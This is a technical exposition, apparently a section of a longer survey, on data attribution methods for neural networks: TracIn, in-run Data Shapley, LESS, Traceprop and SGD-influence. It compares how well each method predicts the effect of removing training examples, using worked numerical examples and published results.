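Pruthi and colleagues tested TracIn mainly by looking for wrong labels. They changed 10% of the labels in CIFAR-10, each to the incorrect class that an already trained model scored highest, and trained a new network on the result. They then ranked the images from highest to lowest by self-influence, which is an image's TracIn score with itself as the query. The first 20% of the ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabelled images, compared with fewer than 50% for influence functions and representer points. Correcting the labels TracIn found also improved test accuracy more than correcting those the other two methods found. TracIn outperformed them on MNIST as well, where the every-step version found the errors only a little faster than the checkpoint sum.

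Self-influence has a simple form:

$$\text{TracInCP}(z,z)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\eta_i\,\big\|\nabla L(z,\theta_{t_i})\big\|^2 .$$

Self-influence is never negative and ranks examples by the size of their own gradients. A mislabelled image tends to have a high loss and therefore a large gradient, which explains why self-influence succeeds at finding mislabelled images. But the test doesn't involve comparing the gradients of two different examples, and predicting the effect of removing an example depends on that comparison. Nautiyal (2026), in *Traceprop*, found that gradient attribution did no better than gradient size alone at detecting wrong labels or planted backdoors.

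The other main result is a test of the first-order approximation. For 100 MNIST test images, Pruthi and colleagues compared the predicted change in loss at each training step with the actual change, and found a correlation of 0.978. This is good evidence that the slope predicts what a whole batch does in one step. However, they had lowered the learning rate and enlarged the batches in their MNIST experiments to reduce noise, which probably made the steps easier to predict. The comparison doesn't test how credit is divided within a batch, or anything that happens after the step. They didn't remove an example and retrain in either experiment.

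### The objection from duplicates

Pruthi and colleagues did not use removal as the standard for measuring influence because it can miss the influence of duplicated examples. If a training set contains two copies of an example, deleting one probably changes nothing, even though the two together may have a large effect. A method that perfectly predicts the effect of removing one example would then give both copies a score of zero.

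An example with a single parameter $\theta$ shows when this happens. Let $\theta$ start at 0, and let the two copies and the query each have the loss $\tfrac12(\theta-1)^2$. Every batch consists of the two copies, the learning rate is 0.1, and the summed gradient is still divided by 2 when a copy is missing. After $k$ steps the query loss is $\tfrac12(0.9)^{2k}$ with both copies, $\tfrac12(0.95)^{2k}$ with one and $\tfrac12$ with neither.

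| Steps | Effect of removing one copy | Effect of removing both | TracIn score of each copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.046 | 0.095 | 0.050 |
| 10 | 0.118 | 0.439 | 0.231 |
| 100 | 0.00002 | 0.500 | 0.263 |

The objection holds fully after 100 steps, when the model has converged. One copy is enough to reach the optimum, so removing the other has almost no effect, while TracIn gives each copy about half of the joint effect. The objection barely applies after a single step, because the model is still far from the optimum and each copy moves it a little closer. The two separate removal effects then add up to nearly the joint effect. Duplicates are therefore a minor problem when removal is used to test influence estimates on a short restart, but they become a serious one as the number of training steps grows.

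Even at 100 steps, removing one copy correctly shows that deleting it changes nothing, and TracIn's 0.263 would be a bad forecast of that result. Removing both copies shows their joint effect, which is 0.500. Retraining without groups of examples therefore answers the objection, but it is hard to know which examples belong together. Many LDS experiments use random subsets that leave out half the data. These omit both copies about a quarter of the time, so the LDS reflects some of their joint effect. If fifty documents contain the same fact, though, a random half will almost never omit them all.

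TracIn has its own problem with duplicates. Suppose the same model is trained on the two copies one after the other, with a learning rate of 0.5. The first copy lowers the query loss from 0.5 to 0.125, and the second lowers it to about 0.031. The first gets four times as much credit only because it came first. The checkpoint sum ignores order, so it gives the copies equal scores, but those scores are small if the model had already learned the content by the first checkpoint.

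Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, encountered this problem with a language model. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts and varied how many differently worded documents stated each fact, up to 50. For each question, they measured what fraction of the $N$ documents stating the answer were among the $N$ highest-scoring documents. With eight checkpoints, TracIn's average never exceeded 35%. Part of the cause is the usual language-model loss, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct token. Its gradient contains the factor $1-p$, so once the model knows a fact, the tokens that state it contribute almost nothing to the score, and most of the score comes from the rest of the document.

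Yu and colleagues replaced the loss with $-\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which removes that factor, and averaged only the ten highest-scoring tokens of each document. A layer-by-layer version of TracIn then found nearly all the right documents on one of their two tasks, so the gradients already contained the information and averaging had obscured it. But this only tests whether the method finds the sources of a fact, and a document can be a source without being needed for the model to learn the fact. When Yu and colleagues removed documents and retrained, on a separate set of facts, they tested the single-checkpoint dot product, not TracIn. Removing its top-ranked documents cut accuracy by 7% without the two changes and by 23% with both.

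### Removing groups and retraining

Two of the people who introduced TracIn later used group removal. In *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022) preferred it to searching for wrong labels because it corresponds more directly to the idea of influence. For each test text, they removed the training texts with the highest scores, retrained, and measured the change in the model's output for the correct class, which should fall when helpful texts are removed. They did the same for the texts with the most negative scores, since removing harmful texts should raise the output. In the toxic comment and news experiments, they removed 10 to 100 of 50,000 training texts at a time. For toxic comments, they averaged ten retrainings for each number removed.

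The experiment compared TracIn on the network's last layer, a common shortcut to save computation, with TracIn on its first layer, which turns words into vectors. The figures are averages over the different numbers of texts removed.

| Task | Last layer, helpful removed | Last layer, harmful removed | First layer, helpful removed | First layer, harmful removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | −0.013 | +0.023 | −0.100 | +0.149 |
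| News topics | −0.021 | +0.028 | −0.166 | +0.130 |
| Sentence pairs | +0.006 | +0.026 | −0.198 | +0.169 |

Removing the groups chosen by last-layer scores hardly changed the output, and for sentence pairs, removing texts scored as helpful moved it slightly in the wrong direction. (The first-layer figures for sentence pairs come from a version that kept only the ten words with the largest gradients in each text.) The original CIFAR-10 experiment also used only the last layer, so its success at finding wrong labels is weak evidence that the scores can predict the effect of removing examples.

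Yeh and colleagues attribute the failure to cancellation. Different texts share many features in the last layer, so each gets a large positive or negative score, and the scores mostly cancel. In a small network for news topics, the average cosine similarity between two texts' gradients was 0.035 in the first layer and 0.23 in the last. The bias parameters, constants that the network adds for every input, were an extreme case. They made up only 102 of the 21,222 parameters outside the word vectors and moved little during training, yet their gradients added up to more than those of all the other parameters. When they were left out, the effect of removing helpful texts strengthened from −0.036 to −0.065.

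Dot products have done better in more recent retraining tests, at least for small models. Traceprop stores a compressed copy of each example's gradient when training uses the example, and later takes its dot product with the query's gradient. On a small transformer trained from scratch, Nautiyal measured an LDS of 0.59 to 0.60 for these plain dot products and 0.64 after a correction for curvature, compared with 0.001 for random scores. Traceprop is related to TracIn but doesn't compute the same checkpoint sum, and an LDS is weaker evidence about single removals. With a larger, 160-million-parameter language model, the retraining results were too noisy to separate any of the methods. Bae and colleagues found that their own method, SOURCE, usually had a higher LDS than TracIn.

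### Cosine normalization

An example with a very large gradient can get an extreme score for almost every query. When Pruthi and colleagues looked for influential texts in a set of encyclopedia articles, they left out the ones that the model had misclassified, because their high losses made them strong influences on many different queries. A common remedy is to divide each dot product by the lengths of the two gradients, which leaves the cosine of the angle between them:

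$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}\eta_i\,\frac{\nabla L(q,\theta_{t_i})\cdot\nabla L(z,\theta_{t_i})}{\|\nabla L(q,\theta_{t_i})\|\;\|\nabla L(z,\theta_{t_i})\|}.$$

The cosine measures only direction. If two examples have gradients in the same direction but one gradient is ten times as long, SGD moves the parameters ten times as far for that example, and to first order, removing it has ten times the effect after one step. The normalized score is the same for both. Normalized scores also no longer add up to the fall in query loss, so normalization makes TracIn worse both at predicting the effect of removing an example and at dividing credit among examples. Normalization can still improve the ranking if the long gradients mostly come from outliers.

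Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models*, compared TracInCP with its normalized form by retraining image generators on random subsets of their data. TracInCP had an LDS of 0.178 on a set of paintings and 0.010 on CIFAR-10, and the normalized form had 0.180 and 0.009. TRAK, which also corrects for overlap among the training examples' gradients, reached 0.273 on the paintings and 0.136 on CIFAR-10. Normalizing barely changed TracInCP's scores, so gradient length was evidently not the main problem for these models.

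### LESS and the Adam update

Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, adapted the checkpoint sum to choose fine-tuning data for a particular skill, given a few examples of it. They made two changes. Since language models usually train with Adam (the optimizer that AdamW modifies), they replaced the example's gradient with the Adam update $\Gamma(z,\theta)$ that the example would cause if it were the whole batch. They also used the cosine:

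$$\text{Inf}_{\text{Adam}}(z,q)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\bar\eta_i\,\cos\!\big(\nabla L(q,\theta_i),\,\Gamma(z,\theta_i)\big),$$

where $\theta_i$ is the checkpoint after epoch $i$ and $\bar\eta_i$ the average learning rate in that epoch. The reason for the cosine was length. The loss of a response is an average over its tokens, and longer responses tend to have smaller gradients, so the plain dot product favoured short responses and led to markedly worse selections.

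The Adam adjustment addresses a mismatch of the kind that Deng and colleagues class as an error of configuration, but the score still doesn't predict the effect of removing an example. $\Gamma$ includes the running average of earlier gradients, which is the same for every candidate and, with the usual $\beta_1$ of 0.9, has nine times the weight of the example's own gradient. A removal prediction would compare the update with the example to the update without it, and most of this shared part would cancel. LESS keeps the shared part, which can change the ranking because it also affects the length of $\Gamma$.

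LESS also needs checkpoints before anyone has chosen the training data. Xia and colleagues get them from a short warmup run of four epochs on a random 5% of about 270,000 candidates. They then score all the candidates, select the top 5% and train the final model on those. Most candidates were not in the warmup run, so their scores make sense only on the second reading of TracInCP, as estimates of what training on them at each checkpoint would have done. Xia and colleagues tested whether the selected data taught the skill, and training on the selected 5% often beat training on the full set. That is a strong result for choosing data to add, but a selection can work well even if its scores would badly rank the effects of removing the selected examples.

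## Dividing credit within one run: in-run Data Shapley

TracIn divides up the fall in query loss, but Pruthi and colleagues did not argue that its shares are fair. Game theory has a standard rule for fair division, the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. It divides a group's joint payoff according to what each member adds to the others.

Suppose documents A and B have almost the same content and document C covers something else. Training on A alone or B alone lowers the query loss by 0.30, and training on C alone lowers it by 0.06. A and B together lower it by 0.36, C with either A or B lowers it by 0.42, and all three lower it by 0.48. If the documents are added one at a time, each gets credit for the extra fall in loss when it is added. A document's Shapley value is its average credit over all six possible orders.

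| Order of joining | Credit to A | Credit to B | Credit to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| A, C, B | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| B, A, C | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| B, C, A | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| C, A, B | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| C, B, A | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.06 |
| Average | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.10 |

The averages add up to 0.48, the total fall in loss. The removal effects are 0.06 for A, 0.06 for B and 0.12 for C, so C has the largest removal effect but the smallest Shapley value. Someone choosing a document to delete needs the removal effects, but the Shapley values may be preferable for dividing a payment among the three authors, because A and B supplied most of what the model learned.

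In general, let $U(S)$ be the payoff, or utility, of a subset $S$ of the $n$ members of a set $D$. The Shapley value of $z$ is

$$\phi_z(U)=\frac1n\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{z\}}\binom{n-1}{|S|}^{-1}\big[U(S\cup\{z\})-U(S)\big].$$

It is the only rule that meets four conditions:

- Null player: a member who never changes the payoff gets nothing.
- Symmetry: two members who always add the same amount get the same share.
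- Linearity: if the payoff is a sum of two payoffs, each share is the sum of the two separate shares.
- Efficiency: the shares add up to the payoff of the whole group.

The original Data Shapley defines $U(S)$ as the performance of a model trained from scratch on $S$. A dataset of 1,000 examples has about $10^{301}$ subsets, so researchers have to sample them, and even sampling takes many training runs. The resulting values also describe the training procedure in general rather than a specific model it produced.

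### One update at a time

Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, avoid retraining by treating each update of a single run as a separate game. The players at step $t$ are the examples in the batch $\mathcal{B}_t$. If only a subset $S$ of them made the update, the parameters would become

$$\tilde\theta_{t+1}(S)=\theta_t-\eta_t\sum_{z\in S}\nabla L(z,\theta_t),$$

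where $\eta_t$ already includes the division by the batch size. A smaller subset leaves places in the batch empty without changing the divisor. With the sign reversed from Wang and colleagues' definition, so that a positive value means help, the utility is the resulting fall in query loss:

$$U_t(S)=L(q,\theta_t)-L\big(q,\tilde\theta_{t+1}(S)\big).$$

An example outside the batch is a null player, so its Shapley value for that step is zero. An example's in-run Data Shapley score is its Shapley value for the summed utility $U(S)=\sum_t U_t(S\cap\mathcal{B}_t)$, which by linearity equals the sum of its values from the separate steps.

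A batch of 16 examples still has 65,536 subsets, too many to try at every step. The first-order approximation makes this unnecessary. Writing $g_z$ for the gradient of example $z$ and $g_q$ for that of the query, both at $\theta_t$, it gives

$$U_t(S)\approx\eta_t\sum_{z\in S}g_q\cdot g_z .$$

Adding $z$ now raises the utility by $\eta_t\,g_q\cdot g_z$ whichever examples have already joined. The average over all orders is therefore the same number:

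$$\phi_z(U_t)\approx\eta_t\,g_q\cdot g_z .$$

Summed over the steps that used $z$, this equals TracIn's score from every step. Wang and colleagues call that score "TracIN-Ideal", but Pruthi and colleagues use TracInIdeal for the exact score before the first-order approximation.

The second-order form adds the curvature of the query loss. With $H_q$ for its Hessian,

$$U_t(S)\approx\eta_t\,g_q\cdot\sum_{z\in S}g_z-\frac{\eta_t^2}{2}\Big(\sum_{z\in S}g_z\Big)^{\!\top}H_q\Big(\sum_{z\in S}g_z\Big).$$

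Multiplying out the second part gives one term for each example with itself and two equal terms for each pair. The first kind belongs to a single example. A pair's terms enter the utility only when both examples have joined, so by symmetry each gets half. This leads to

$$\phi_z(U_t)\approx\eta_t\,g_q\cdot g_z-\frac{\eta_t^2}{2}\,g_z^\top H_q\sum_{x\in\mathcal{B}_t}g_x .$$

Removing $z$ from the batch would eliminate every pair term that involves $z$, so a removal prediction includes all of each interaction, while $z$'s Shapley score includes half. In the earlier one-parameter example with two copies in every batch, each copy's first-order score after one step was 0.05. The second-order score is 0.0475, while removing one copy raises the query loss by 0.04625. After a single update, credit and removal effect agree to first order and differ slightly at second order.

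The sum in the formula covers only the current batch, so the second-order term can spread credit among similar examples only within a batch, not across the whole training set as Wang and colleagues suggest. Two copies of a document will seldom land in the same batch of 16, so the term will seldom divide credit between them.

### Dot products from ordinary backward passes

Training computes gradients in a backward pass, which works from the loss back through the layers. This normally produces only the sum of the gradients over the batch. Computing each example's gradient separately would take one backward pass per example, and each stored gradient would be as large as the model.

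Wang and colleagues get the dot products without forming those lists, using what they call the ghost dot-product. A linear layer multiplies an input vector $a$ by a table of weights. During the backward pass, the computer finds a vector $b$, the derivative of the example's loss with respect to the layer's outputs. The gradient for the weights is the table of all products of an entry of $a$ with an entry of $b$, and the dot product of two such tables is

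$$(a_1\cdot a_2)(b_1\cdot b_2).$$

For example, let $a_1=(1,2)$, $b_1=(3,1)$, $a_2=(2,0)$ and $b_2=(1,-1)$. The dot products $a_1\cdot a_2$ and $b_1\cdot b_2$ are both 2, so their product is 4. The full tables give the same result. The first has rows $(3,1)$ and $(6,2)$, the second has rows $(2,-2)$ and $(0,0)$, and multiplying matching entries and adding them gives $6-2=4$. Each token in a text has its own vectors $a$ and $b$, so the calculation adds up these products over all pairs with one token from each text.

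The program adds the query to the batch for the backward pass, so a single pass yields the vectors for the query and every training example. It then leaves the query out of the update. The second-order term takes one more backward pass, because the product of $H_q$ with the batch's summed gradient is the same for every example. In the published version of the paper, Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2025) timed the method on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. Ordinary training processed 76.2 examples per second, compared with 70.5 with first-order scores and 34.4 with second-order scores. Computing first-order scores from separate gradients cut the speed to 4.2 examples per second.

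This makes TracIn's every-step score practical to compute, but only for queries chosen before training starts. For later queries, Wang and colleagues suggest approximating the scores from saved checkpoints, but warn that the result can depend heavily on the choice of checkpoints.

### Does the total describe training on a subset?

Wang and colleagues present the scores as each example's contribution to the specific model that the run produced. Their argument has four steps.

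1. At each update, $U_t(S)$ is the fall in query loss if only the examples in $S$ had made that update.
2. The Shapley value divides this fall fairly among the batch.
3. By linearity, adding up the values over all updates gives the Shapley value of the total utility $U(S)$.
4. $U(S)$ is the fall in loss over the whole run if training had used only $S$.

The first step is true by definition for SGD. The second holds if one accepts the four conditions as an account of fairness, and the third is a valid use of linearity. The fourth is false for most subsets, because every $U_t(S)$ in the total utility starts from $\theta_t$, the parameters the parent run reached by training on all its data. A model trained only on $S$ would diverge from the parent run at the first missing example and compute its later gradients at different parameters.

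The difference can be large. For the earlier case in which the one-parameter model trained on the two copies one after the other, the exact figures are:

| | First copy | Second copy |
|---|---|---|
| In-run score | 0.375 | 0.094 |
| Fall in loss after training on this copy alone | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Removal effect | 0.094 | 0.094 |
| Shapley value from retraining | 0.234 | 0.234 |

Training on the second copy alone would lower the loss by 0.375, four times the value of $U(S)$ for that subset. The symmetry condition still holds formally, because the two copies add different amounts to $U$. But it no longer guarantees that identical examples get equal credit.

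An example can also score zero even though the final result depends on it. Suppose a model has two parameters, $x$ and $y$, both starting at 0, and the query loss is $\tfrac12(y-1)^2$. The first example has the loss $\tfrac12(x-1)^2$ and the second has the loss $-xy$. With a learning rate of 1, the first update moves $x$ to 1 and leaves the query loss at 0.5. The second moves $y$ to 1 and reduces the query loss to 0. The in-run scores are therefore 0 and 0.5. Without the first example, $x$ would have stayed at 0, so the second example's gradient would have been zero and the query loss would have stayed at 0.5. Removing the second example would also have left the query loss at 0.5, so the removal effect is 0.5 for both examples.

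Like TracInIdeal scores, exact in-run scores add up to the total fall in query loss over the parent run. First-order and second-order scores add up to the corresponding approximation of that fall. For a recorded run, the calculation has no sampling noise and gives the same scores every time, but this does not make them better predictions of a removal effect.

Wang and colleagues recognise part of the difficulty. They note that a run's outcome depends on the order of its examples, whereas the Shapley value requires a payoff that depends only on which examples are in the set. They add that extending the Shapley conditions to sequences is not straightforward. They avoid the problem by defining utility separately for each training step, but they do not solve it.

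This matters for the use Wang and colleagues have in mind, paying the owners of training data. In one experiment they traced a mathematical text to the different kinds of document in the Pile, a large public text collection, over the first 10,000 updates. General web pages contributed positively at first, then negatively, and then hardly at all. The average score of every kind of document shrank towards zero as training went on. Wang and colleagues see these changes as information that retraining-based values cannot capture, and they are useful for studying how a model learns. They are harder to defend as a basis for payment, because the owner of a document that a random shuffle placed late in training would tend to receive less than the owner of an equally good one placed early.

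### Accuracy within one update

Wang and colleagues checked the approximations on GPT-2. For each of 20 random subsets of a batch, they compared the predicted change in query loss with the actual change when only that subset was used for the update. After they dropped the most extreme 20% of cases, the average error at a learning rate of 0.0001 was below 10% for the first-order form and below 4% for the second-order form. At 0.001, the errors were below 5% and 2%. A larger step should make the approximation worse, but they attribute the larger errors at the smaller rate to dividing by very small changes in loss.

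A random subset contains about half the batch, so errors for single examples may partly cancel. In the published version, Wang and colleagues tested the individual scores. They took GPT-2 after 3,500 updates and estimated each example's one-step Shapley value from 1,000 random orderings of a batch of 16. At a learning rate of 0.0006, the first- and second-order scores both had a rank correlation of 0.99 with these estimates. At 0.005, far above the usual range for such models, the correlation fell to 0.79. The second-order term did not notably improve predictions of changes in loss, which suggests that interactions within a batch matter little at normal learning rates.

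This experiment amounts to a one-step restart from a checkpoint, averaged over many subsets. It is strong evidence for the approximation, but the utility assumes an SGD update, while the listed training settings specify AdamW. The test therefore doesn't show how removing an example would have changed the run's actual update. Neither version of the paper reports a restart in which training continues after the changed update, so the experiments don't test whether the scores predict the effect of a removal over more than one step.

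### Retraining without the negative scores

Wang and colleagues did retrain after removing a large group of training sequences. They trained GPT-2 for 20,000 updates on text from the Pile and scored each sequence by its effect on the Pile's validation set. About 16% of the sequences had negative second-order scores. They removed these and trained another model on the rest for 10,000 updates with the same settings. It reached a test loss of 3.75 in about 25% fewer updates than the original run, and filtering by first-order scores gave a similar gain. Removing sequences by influence-function scores also sped up training, though slightly less. Results were similar for Pythia-410M, a larger language model.

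The number of updates needn't have biased the comparison. With 16 sequences per batch, the first run used 320,000 sequences, of which about 269,000 remained after filtering. The second run needed only 160,000, so it didn't have to repeat any. Some of the removed sequences were useless, such as blank documents and long strings of digits. Others looked normal, and Wang and colleagues think these scored badly because they differed from the validation text. The experiment supports using negative scores to clean a corpus, but it doesn't test the sizes of the scores or their order within the removed or the retained sequences. A method that removed only blank documents would also have achieved some of the gain.

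Wang and colleagues also compared in-run scores with retraining-based Shapley values on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, 10% of them mislabelled. They estimated the retraining-based values from 1,000 training runs. In one test, they measured the probability that a method ranks a mislabelled image as worse than a correctly labelled one. Random scores would give 0.5. In the other, they trained a network on only the highest-scoring images.

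| Method | Finding wrong labels | Accuracy with top 20% | Accuracy with top 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-run, first order | 0.678 | 34.4% | 54.1% |
| In-run, second order | 0.680 | 34.2% | 54.4% |
| Shapley from retraining | 0.582 | 31.7% | 52.7% |
| Influence function | 0.654 | 32.0% | 53.0% |
| Random choice | – | 35.0% | 52.5% |

The in-run scores did better than the retraining-based values on both tests, although a random choice beat both when the network trained on only a fifth of the images. Wang and colleagues attribute the retraining-based values' poor results to sampling error and randomness in training. They describe the comparison only as a sanity check and do not report how closely the two sets of scores agreed, so it gives no evidence that in-run scores approximate Shapley values from retraining.

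### A version for Adam

In February 2026, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, replaced the SGD update in the utility with an Adam update. To separate the examples' shares again, Ding and colleagues hold Adam's divisor at its value before the current step, which makes the update linear in each example's gradient. With the sign changed so that positive means help, their score for one step is

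$$\phi_z\approx\eta_t\,g_q\cdot\frac{c_1 m_{t-1}}{A_t}+\eta_t\,g_q\cdot\frac{c_2\,g_z}{A_t},\qquad A_t=\sqrt{\hat v_{t-1}}+\varepsilon .$$

All divisions are elementwise. $m_{t-1}$ is the running average of earlier gradients, and with $\beta_1=0.9$ the constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ approach 0.9 and 0.1. The second term is TracIn's dot product with a separate weight for each parameter, and the ghost technique can still compute it. Computing these scores during GPT-2 training reduced its speed to 95% of normal.

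The first term, like the shared part of the LESS score, doesn't depend on $z$, so it doesn't belong in a removal prediction. The formula also gives the full first term to an example with a zero gradient, which wouldn't change the update and, as a null player, should get no credit. The shared amount doesn't affect rankings within a batch, but it can affect rankings across batches because it differs from batch to batch. The second term alone, divided by the batch size, would be the more natural estimate of a one-step removal effect.

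Ding and colleagues compared scores with the loss changes from explicit one-step Adam updates. Their formula had a correlation of 0.999 with the measured changes and the SGD version had 0.843, which is good evidence that the optimizer matters even over one step. The fast form of the calculation had a correlation of 0.98 with the exact form, though only 0.75 in the first ten updates. Ding and colleagues also estimated Shapley values by retraining under SGD and under Adam, and the two sets of estimates had a correlation of only 0.058. That figure is harder to interpret without a repeat under the same optimizer, since two noisy sets of estimates would disagree anyway.

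They then scored 5,000 film reviews from SST-2, a standard test of classifying opinions as positive or negative, and retrained a small language model without the lowest-scoring reviews, the highest-scoring reviews or a random set. The accuracies are averages over three seeds.

| Share removed | AdamW: lowest | AdamW: random | AdamW: highest | SGD: lowest | SGD: random | SGD: highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
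| 10% | 88.8% | 87.0% | 85.6% | 83.9% | 81.3% | 81.2% |
| 20% | 87.2% | 86.8% | 86.1% | 82.3% | 77.1% | 76.5% |
| 30% | 86.8% | 86.0% | 85.0% | 71.2% | 67.6% | 63.8% |

The order is right in every row, but some gaps are tiny. With AdamW and 20% removed, dropping the lowest-scoring reviews instead of random ones raised accuracy by 0.35 percentage points, or about three of the 872 validation reviews. Ding and colleagues conclude from the lower SGD accuracies that SGD-based scores are a poor guide for models trained with Adam, but the experiment used SGD scores only for models trained with SGD, so it doesn't test that. Those models were less accurate even with random removal, and the SGD scores beat random removal by more than the Adam scores did. On a small text generator, removing the lowest-scoring 20% of examples gave a lower validation loss than removing a random 20%. Ding and colleagues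 report no checkpoint restart beyond the one-step comparison.

### Keeping gradients for later queries

Traceprop, which Nautiyal released in September 2026, avoids the need to choose the query before training, because it stores a compressed gradient, or sketch, for each example. For a linear layer, the gradient of a text is a sum over tokens of the products $b_ka_k^\top$. Traceprop shortens both vectors with fixed random matrices $P$ and $Q$ before multiplying them:

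$$S_z=\sum_k (Pb_k)(Qa_k)^\top .$$

If both matrices reduce their vectors to eight numbers, each layer's gradient becomes a table of 64 numbers. On average over the random choice of $P$ and $Q$, the dot product of two sketches equals that of the full gradients. Traceprop also adds up $(Pb_k)(Pb_k)^\top$ and $(Qa_k)(Qa_k)^\top$ over the training data to get two small matrices, $\hat G$ and $\hat A$, for each layer. The score of $z$ for a query is then

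$$\sum_{\text{layers}}\operatorname{tr}\!\big(S_q^\top\,\hat G^{-1}S_z\,\hat A^{-1}\big),$$

with a small constant added to each matrix before inversion. The inverses correct for curvature, much as the inverse Hessian does in the classical influence function. Saving the sketches and matrices added 2.6% to training time for a model with 1 billion parameters and 11.3% for one with 6.9 billion.

Nautiyal retrained models on random subsets of the data rather than restarting from checkpoints. Besides the small transformer, he tested models in which training changed only the final layer. The LDS was 0.47 for a final layer trained on top of a frozen GPT-2, and 0.62 to 0.88 for simple models trained on tabular data.

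Traceprop's scores aren't Shapley values, and they don't add up to the fall in query loss. Adding up to it would require the query's gradient at every step, but a query that arrives after training has a gradient only at the finished model. The finished model is the right place to measure that gradient when predicting how removing an example changes the query's loss at the end of the run. The prediction would also have to include how the missing example changes every later update, and Traceprop has at most a rough correction for that.

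## Carrying an example's effect through later steps

When an example is missing from one update, every later update starts from slightly different parameters. Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019), in *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD*, worked out how this difference in parameters changes over the rest of the run. They call the difference the example's SGD-influence, and later papers use the same name for the method of estimating it.

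Let $\Delta_k=\theta'_k-\theta_k$ be the shift at step $k$, where $\theta'$ is the path of the run without example $z$. Suppose only the batch at step $s$ contains $z$. Without $z$, that update lacks one term, so

$$\Delta_{s+1}=\frac{\eta_s}{B}\,\nabla L(z,\theta_s).$$

From then on, both runs use the same batches but compute the gradients at different parameters. Subtracting one update from the other gives

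$$\Delta_{k+1}=\Delta_k-\frac{\eta_k}{B}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{B}_k}\big[\nabla L(x,\theta'_k)-\nabla L(x,\theta_k)\big]\approx(I-\eta_kH_k)\,\Delta_k .$$

Here $H_k$ is the average Hessian of the batch, and $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. The approximation is the earlier one for how gradients change as the parameters move. Each later step therefore multiplies the shift by one more matrix. The dot product of the final shift with the query gradient gives the predicted removal effect:

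$$R_s(z)\approx\frac{\eta_s}{B}\,\nabla L(q,\theta_T)^\top(I-\eta_{T-1}H_{T-1})\cdots(I-\eta_{s+1}H_{s+1})\,\nabla L(z,\theta_s).$$

The same expression can be derived by differentiation. If $z$ has weight $1+\epsilon$ in the update at step $s$, then setting $\epsilon=-1$ removes it. The unrolled derivative for SGD is the derivative of the final query loss with respect to $\epsilon$, taken at $\epsilon=0$ through every later step. It equals exactly minus the right-hand side.

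TracIn's term for the same update omits the matrix product and evaluates the query gradient at $\theta_s$ instead of $\theta_T$. The two formulas nearly agree for an example in the last batch but can differ greatly for one in an early batch.

### High and low curvature

In the simple case where the Hessian stays the same throughout, each step multiplies the shift along a direction in which the training loss has curvature $\sigma$ by $1-\eta\sigma$. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 5, the shift halves at every step, and about a thousandth of it remains after ten steps. With the same learning rate and a curvature of 0.01, 37% of it remains after 1,000 steps.

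In a steep direction, the other examples pull both runs back towards the same place. Bae and colleagues describe this as forgetting the components of the parameters in high-curvature directions. In a flat direction, little pulls the runs together, so the shift persists. Where the loss curves downwards, the shift grows. With a curvature of −0.01, it would be 2.7 times as large after 1,000 steps. An early example can therefore affect the final model a great deal, but mostly along directions that later data barely affected.

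The inverse Hessian in the classical influence function can also be derived from this product. Wang and colleagues, who defined the single-occurrence removal effect, averaged the unrolled formula over all the steps at which an example might have appeared. They assumed a constant learning rate, and parameters and Hessians that hardly change during the run, conditions that real training runs rarely meet. Along a direction with curvature $\sigma$, the average then contains the sum $1+(1-\eta\sigma)+(1-\eta\sigma)^2+\dots$, which approaches $1/(\eta\sigma)$ in a long run. The learning rate cancels, leaving a division by the curvature in each direction, which is equivalent to multiplying by the inverse Hessian.

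### A three-step example

Suppose a model has one parameter, $\theta$, which starts at 0, and the learning rate is 0.5. Training uses three examples, A, B and C, once each in that order. Each has the loss $\tfrac12(\theta-a)^2$, with $a=4$ for A, 0 for B and 2 for C, so its gradient is $\theta-a$. The query loss is $\tfrac12(\theta-3)^2$, which starts at 4.5.

| Example | Parameter before | Example's gradient | Query gradient | Parameter after | Query loss after |
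|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −4 | −3 | 2 | 0.5 |
| B | 2 | 2 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 1 | −1 | −2 | 1.5 | 1.125 |

At the final parameter, 1.5, the query gradient is −1.5. Every loss has a curvature of 1, so each later step multiplies a shift in the parameter by $1-0.5=0.5$.

We measure each example's removal effect by skipping its update and replaying the others. Without A, the parameter stays at 0 through B's update and C moves it to 1, so the final query loss is 2. Without B, A moves the parameter to 2 and C leaves it there, so the loss is 0.5. Without C, the run ends at 1 and the loss is 2.

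| | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in query loss at the step | $4.5-0.5=4$ | $0.5-2=-1.5$ | $2-1.125=0.875$ | 3.375 |
| Gradient sum | $0.5(-3)(-4)=6$ | $0.5(-1)(2)=-1$ | $0.5(-2)(-1)=1$ | 6 |
| Unrolled derivative | $0.5(-1.5)(0.5)(0.5)(-4)=0.75$ | $0.5(-1.5)(0.5)(2)=-0.75$ | $0.5(-1.5)(-1)=0.75$ | 0.75 |
| Removal effect | $2-1.125=0.875$ | $0.5-1.125=-0.625$ | $2-1.125=0.875$ | 1.125 |

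A's gradient-sum score is six times C's, but removing either example has the same effect. A moved the parameter by 2 and C moved it by 0.5. Each of the two later steps halved A's contribution, leaving 0.5, so the run ends at 1 instead of 1.5 if either example is removed. The unrolled derivative includes the halving and gives A and C the same score.

The one-step falls are the better measure for dividing credit because they add up to 3.375, the whole reduction in query loss from 4.5 to 1.125. The removal effects add up to only 1.125.

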